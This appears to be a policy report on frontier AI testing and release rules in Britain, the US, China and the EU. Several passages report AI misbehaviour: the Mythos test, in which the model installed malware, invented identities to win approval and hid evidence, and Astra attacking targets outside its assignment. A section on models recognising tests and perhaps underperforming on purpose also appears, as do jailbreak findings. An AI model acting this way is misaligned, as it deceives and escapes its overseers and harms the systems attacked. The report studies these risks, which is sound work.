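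Luck cannot explain the Zero Energy results, but a mistake in the set-up makes them harder to interpret. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI accidentally gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login details. The test therefore showed much more about what the models could do once inside a network than about whether they could get in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. The newer model's median cost per successful attack was $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor.

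The NCSC urged organisations to strengthen their defences but warned against reading too much into the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

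AISI also checks whether models take harmful actions without being asked. Eastern Eye described a test in which Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this by tampering with software that the targets relied on. The comparison with the older model is probably more informative than the 29.2% itself, which depends on how much the scenario encouraged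 attacks outside the assignment.

### Short access

A tester with too little time may miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find. AISI's best public evidence on this comes from its attempts to find universal jailbreaks. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported the results of two years of tests. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

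That is good news about safeguards, but it makes short tests less useful. Testers could once show in an afternoon that a model's protections were weak. If they find no jailbreak in a stronger model in that time, they may only have needed another day. CAISI gave no minimum period of access when it announced its May 2026 agreements.

Testers can partly make up for a short testing period by preparing and automating their tasks in advance. They can also continue testing after release, which the American agreements provide for, but anything they find then is already available to attackers.

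### Versions that differ from the released one

The version an institute tests often differs from the one customers receive, because the developer may still be training the model or may have removed safeguards at the testers' request. With Zero Energy, AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and said that the results did not describe the models as the public would use them. OpenAI likewise said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the launched model had stricter protections.

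OpenAI's reply is reasonable, but it concerns a different question. AISI's 12 successes out of 12 in a test without safeguards are strong evidence of how much harm a user could do if the safeguards failed, but a separate test is needed to measure how likely they are to fail. The most useful test would run the same attack on the model with and without safeguards, and give testers several days to get past the safeguards on the released version. AISI's December results cover only the version without safeguards.

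The released version may also be more capable than the tested one. A developer may improve a model after the testers have finished, and customers may connect it to tools that the testers never tried. To address this, an institute can test several versions during training and repeat the most important tests after launch. It can buy access to a public model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

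### Models that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measures how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. Models had to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The study is more than a year old, so it probably understates what the best current models can do.

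Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Anthropic found some evidence of this when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

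When a model recognises that it is being tested, how much this weakens the result depends on what the testers wanted to know. A model cannot fake a success on Zero Energy, so recognition does not undermine a success there, though it could undermine a failure, since the model might perform badly on purpose. In a test of unprompted behaviour, such as AISI's on Astra, recognition could skew the result in either direction. The model may behave better than usual, or it may attack more freely because it has worked out that the targets are fake.

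Testers respond by making their scenarios more realistic, such as by copying the files and interruptions of a real office. They also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, although a model may detect one without writing about it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, argues more generally that testers should examine every step an agent took, because a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake made earlier. Checking each step takes far more staff time than scoring answers, which is a problem for a small institute.

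### The American centre stops publishing

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since.

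In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The White House also made the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models and advising other agencies in private.

The halt was apparently partial. NIST's page on the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre has also continued to work on testing guidance, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns how much a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. The main loss seems to be public results on American models, to which the voluntary agreements give the centre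 special access.

When the centre keeps its results secret, researchers cannot check its methods and the public cannot compare its findings with the developer's. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker choose a tool. But AISI has published success rates and general descriptions without including instructions for an attack.

The centre's independence came into question in the autumn. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to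 the White House* cited two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The critics' fear is difficult to test while the findings stay private.

The centre is short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget and a small fraction of what it costs to develop one leading model. The sum has not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Kratsios told Congress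 in July that more resources would help the centre recruit experts who can earn much more in industry.

OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger centre. It may have done so because it respects the centre's testers, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian office it knows to security agencies that might delay a launch.

### The dispute over early access

Anthropic had always let AISI test its models before release until 1 September 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without AISI testing it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he also said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

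On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this the policy for every new frontier model.

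Giving American agencies a head start makes some sense, because a new model may find flaws in government systems that officials would like to repair before anyone else learns of them. But AISI has more money than CAISI and publishes more of its results. If AISI gets access only at the last moment, a model could receive less testing before launch, particularly if the company has already set the release date.

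The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated a Telegraph report on 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits his lobbying for the reversal. It is unclear whether American agencies still test models first.

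Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. AISI may have lacked access to some models for longer, since it had already missed Mythos 5.1. But ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

Britain's agreements are with companies, but a request from Washington was apparently enough to interrupt them. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could require developers to share a model before selling it in Britain. But if Washington asked an American company to wait before sharing a model, the company might launch it later in Britain or not at all.

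### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works mainly on shared methods, and NIST has published a set of key practices and open questions. Membership does not give an institute the right to see a model, but shared methods would let small institutes rely on larger ones' results if the larger institutes publish them.

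Britain is now trying to build on AISI's reputation. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He offered AISI's expertise to other governments and asked developers to cooperate with its evaluations. AISI is also due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

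Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI wrote that it was highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

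## China's registration of AI services, and the release of open weights, 2023 to 2026

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has reviewed chatbots before launch since August 2023. It can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, whereas the British and American institutes can test a model but cannot stop its launch. The CAC tests mainly for forbidden content, and the rules apply to services rather than to the models behind them. They therefore don't cover companies that only publish a model's weights, which is a large gap because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of the strongest open models.

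### Filing before launch

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. A company or university that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

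The regulator's draft would have required a security assessment for every public service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Officials have read this broadly, so a chatbot open to everyone normally has to file. The provider goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that runs from subversion to breaches of privacy.
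2. It writes a bank of test questions, runs them on its model and scores the answers.
3. It submits the results with its filing, and also files details of its algorithms under earlier rules on recommendation systems.
4. The CAC's provincial office reviews the documents and usually tries the service itself before passing the case to the national office. A company that builds on another company's approved model goes through a simpler local registration.
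5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the provider launches it.
6. After launch, the provider must remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it and report what happened. It must also assess the model again after an important update.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls this system a licensing regime, which seems right, although on paper it looks like a notification duty. The measures tell providers to carry out an assessment and file, but not what officials must find before a service can open. In practice, companies wait for the listing. Officials can hold a product back by leaving its file open, and the measures themselves set no deadline. If a provider refuses to correct violations, officials can order it to suspend its service. They can also have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

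### What the test questions look for

The tests follow *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024 that already required providers to run the assessment themselves and submit a report when they filed.

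| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result expected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

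Only the 90% figure is in the standard's main text. The others come from an appendix of reference methods.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individuals' rights. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

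These tests check the content of a model's answers. A question about building a bomb could come under terrorism or illegal material, but the provider only records whether the model gave an unacceptable answer. None of the model tests measures whether it could plan a computer break-in over several hours, as AISI's cyber ranges do. A model that was excellent at hacking could pass them all if it refused harmful requests.

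The 90% pass mark would also be weak protection against someone who wanted instructions for a weapon and could keep asking. It makes more sense for offensive content, because it applies to the model's raw answers, which the provider can still filter before users see them. The provider writes its own test questions, so the score depends partly on how hard they are. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

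### Promises about dangerous capabilities

Chinese work on dangerous capabilities has mostly been voluntary. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the country's AI Industry Alliance, including a commitment to test models before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Like the Western frameworks, it uses thresholds, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, among other risks.

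Official guidance has moved in the same direction. Version 2.0 of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists misuse of weapons knowledge and loss of control as risks, but it does not bind developers. Signing the alliance's commitments is also not strong evidence of what a developer does in practice, since DeepSeek signed them and still failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

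The binding rules have focused more on what users see. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. Rules on human-like AI services, such as artificial companions, took effect in July 2026. Their draft dealt with emotional dependence and users in distress, which are serious problems but have little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a power station. More rules may follow. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

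### Publishing weights without a service

On a plain reading, the 2023 measures do not apply to a company that only uploads a model's weights, because it is not offering the Chinese public a service. A company that builds a chatbot on those weights for Chinese users does have to file. The national standard covers models that run on a user's own device, but it is written for models that the supplier activates and keeps updating, which nobody can enforce once other people have copied the weights.

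Other governments' rules have similar gaps. The European Union exempts open models from some duties, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the American framework has not covered open models so far.

The Chinese government has supported open models while looking for ways to control them. In early July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointing out that Xi had asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

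On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding advanced AI to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or detailed design of a model that passed any of three thresholds:

- **10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.** The largest Chinese models released by then had used an estimated fifth of this.
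- **Two trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models had reached this size, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.
- **A place in the world's top ten** on public rankings of performance, usage, safety or other qualities.

The second threshold matters more than the first for Chinese developers. They have less computing power than their American rivals, and many build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task, which keeps training compute low. The third could cover almost any good model, because rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify a ranking body. The Straits Times describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. If that condition applied to all three thresholds, the rule would be narrower than ChinaTalk's account suggests.

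The draft export controls would reverse the filing system's approach. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could keep using a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, but the weights would need a licence. Controlling the weights is sensible because a developer cannot take them back after release. But the government also promised automatic licensing for some exports of open-source technology. If the licence is automatic, officials would have a record of each release but little chance to stop it.

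The proposal also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Developers already have to register controlled exports, and according to ChinaTalk, the wording of the registration form may cover open-weight releases.

By mid-November, Chinese companies had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The proposed rules may have contributed, since they would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba's decision is limited evidence of greater caution, because its Qwen3-Max was already available only through an API in September 2025, according to a table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Keeping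 a flagship closed also makes it easier to charge for.

### Testing for the worst case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer vet users or withdraw the model, because anyone, including criminals, can download and keep a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the model's own refusals among the few protections left on private copies. Attackers can often remove those refusals with further training, but AISI's testers did not need to. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

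A developer can prepare for this by attacking its own model before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers gave the model web access and trained it on tasks related to creating a threat, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

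The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that some other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so the marginal risk looked small. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

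This is much better evidence than a test of the model as published, because OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of 2025. Later training methods can add abilities to published weights, and no test before release can fully measure what they will add. For example, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai added that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". Outsiders who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could in principle have attempted something similar, though probably not as well.

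### A delay before the weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it would strengthen the safeguards and give selected security partners access in a controlled environment. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the weights once they were public.

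The company published them that month under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two weeks were useful if partners repaired important flaws in that time. Partners could do little about flaws nobody had found yet, and an attacker can remove the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened.

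The French developer Mistral also released a model in stages, previewing Mistral Large 4 through its API before the weights were due. A preview lets a developer see how people misuse a model while the developer can still correct the faults or cancel publication of the weights. Much of the benefit depends on whether the developer would actually cancel, which will be difficult if it has already promised the weights to customers.

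### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by comparing an open model's release date with that of a closed model that performed about as well. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open models released between January and May 2026 were four months behind on average. The difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

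AISI measured hacking separately, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. In July 2026 it concluded that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models it had tested in 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer result for GLM-5.3.

| Test | Open model | Months behind |
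|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models, average | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The last figure for V4-Pro is longer than AISI's headline range because the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time. Open models seem to lag less on short tasks than on long attacks, though AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer of those tests. AISI also thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models, since it did not tune its methods to them.

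The evidence does not show that the gap is steadily closing. AISI's comparison ended before the big improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match them. The Decoder reports that, in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models at developing exploits. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

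Open models are also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it lacks an ability that the attack requires.

### What a few months are worth

The short gap between closed and open models is a serious argument against relying on restrictions on closed models. If Anthropic gives a strong hacking model only to vetted companies and an open model matches it six months later, criminals then have the same ability, with no account that can be suspended and no company monitoring their use. Everyone else, including defenders, has gone six months without the better model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on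 American models had blocked its requests.

AISI replies that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. This is a good argument for software, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the head start ends. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than six months.

Even a software fix protects users only once it reaches them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, similarly argues that hospitals cannot change their defences as quickly as a criminal gang changes its tactics. The months of early access are therefore most useful when given to organisations that maintain widely used software and can get updates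 out fast.

The restrictions may affect how many months defenders get. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If open models learn much of their ability this way, withholding a closed model's hacking answers would lengthen the gap between closed and open models as well as protect users directly. The GLM-5.3 result is consistent with that but does not prove it. Epoch AI's measure put GLM-5.3, released in August, six or seven months behind, level with the closed models of January or February. Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic kept for vetted users, appeared after that, so the best open model had not yet caught up with it. Chinese policy could lengthen the gap further if export licences turn out not to be granted automatically, or if other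 developers follow Alibaba in keeping their best weights private.

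## The European Union writes release duties into law, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to models themselves, unlike China's filing system. It puts duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose model and supplies it in Europe, even if they only publish the weights. Developers do not need approval before release. But since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to investigate developers, and the Commission can fine them or restrict their models.

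The duties had applied for a year by then. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement for models.

### Duties for ordinary and advanced models

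The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and training it took more than 10²³ FLOP. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of any such model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has "systemic risk".

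The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and can seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

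Article 52, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, tells a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once a model has high-impact capabilities or the developer knows that it will. Article 54 makes developers outside the EU appoint a representative there. The further duties for models with systemic risk are in RGPD's *Article 55*. The developer must:

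- "perform model evaluation" with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, sale or use;
- "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents;
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

These four duties require taking certain steps and keeping evidence of them. None depends on an official approving the model.

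### Estimating training compute

A developer can predict whether it will have to notify the Commission, because Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For most language models, a good estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

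Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The model would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The developer would know this from its plans, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission could end long before the model was finished.

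The estimate is lower for models that use only part of the network for each token, because only the active parameters count. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the EU threshold, although the model is five times as large as the first one. Training compute also does not measure gains from better data, distillation or longer reasoning when the model is used.

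A fixed number can also catch too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross it too. The Act has some remedies for both problems. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and the developer of a model above it can try to show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The 10²⁵ figure was still in the law in July 2026.

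### What the Code of Practice asks for

Phrases such as "state of the art" don't tell a developer which tests to run. In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the detail. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divided that chapter into ten commitments. Together with Article 52, they produce this timetable:

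| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the condition in Article 51, or learning that it will | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release in the EU | Approves its safety framework |
| Within five business days of approving it | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| By release in the EU | Submits a Model Report |
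| At least every six months, with some exceptions | Updates the report on its most capable models |
| Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident | Sends a first incident report |

The framework resembles those OpenAI and Anthropic had already published, with capability thresholds for each main risk and safeguards for each threshold. The developer also estimates when it will reach the next threshold and states whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in its release decisions.

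The developer then analyses the risks of the particular model by writing scenarios of how harm could happen, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. Some tests must be open-ended, to look for behaviour nobody predicted. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, so the complaint about OpenAI's framework, that nobody can tell how much remaining risk is too much, also applies to the Code.

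A company that has signed the Code can then continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error in case, for example, the tests missed some of the model's abilities. If the risks are too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the analysis, and if necessary hold the model back, restrict access or recall it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but it still has this commitment as a signatory. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as with the Seoul promise, but under the Code a regulator can read the company's reasoning and disagree.

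The rules on outside evaluation go further than the voluntary agreements with government institutes. Before release, a developer either brings in independent evaluators or justifies not doing so. After release, it gives a suitable number of them free access to the most capable version on sale, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may skip this if the new model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The developer promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections should reduce evaluators' fear of losing access, which the Stanford report on foundation models described, but the developer still chooses the evaluators and can choose different ones next time.

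Finally, the developer submits its Model Report, which makes a detailed case that the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that case would fail. The report also includes the relevant test results, any available outside reports, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to see whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because something in the test broke. The developer can black out passages only if national security law requires it. That exception could matter to American developers if US agencies classify their findings.

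A developer may send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim version straight away, with its reasons for going ahead. A three-week delay does little harm if the developer can switch the model off, but with open weights, thousands of people could download the model before the full evidence arrives.

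### Who signed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said in July 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. He had a point about outside evaluators, because Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, and the detailed rules on outsiders are in the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable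 models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the Code. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta can argue that good internal testing is adequate, but it doesn't know what the Commission will accept. The signatories have a clearer route, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

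### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Model Report and several other steps depend on when a developer "places" a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Launching a chatbot or API for European customers clearly qualifies, but two other cases are harder to classify.

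The first is a model offered only to vetted users. The definition does not require a minimum number of customers or public access. A developer that gave a hacking model to three approved banks in Frankfurt would almost certainly have placed the model on the market. The Code supports this reading because it lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce a model's risks and does not suggest that this removes the duties.

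The answer is less clear if every approved organisation is outside Europe. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of mostly American companies, including Apple and JPMorgan. In June 2026, the British government was the only known user outside the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic could have argued that it had not yet supplied the model in the EU. But large American companies have European offices, and giving staff there access could count as supplying it. Giving access to a public agency that only wants to test the model looks less like commercial supply.

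The second hard case is a model used only inside the company that developed it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer that never sells a model can argue that the model stays in this category permanently.

There are also good arguments that the duties begin before launch. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, which would make little sense otherwise. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, exempts models used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code of a commercial product might not qualify. Under the same recital, models with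 systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital cannot override a definition in the Act, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains the research exclusion.

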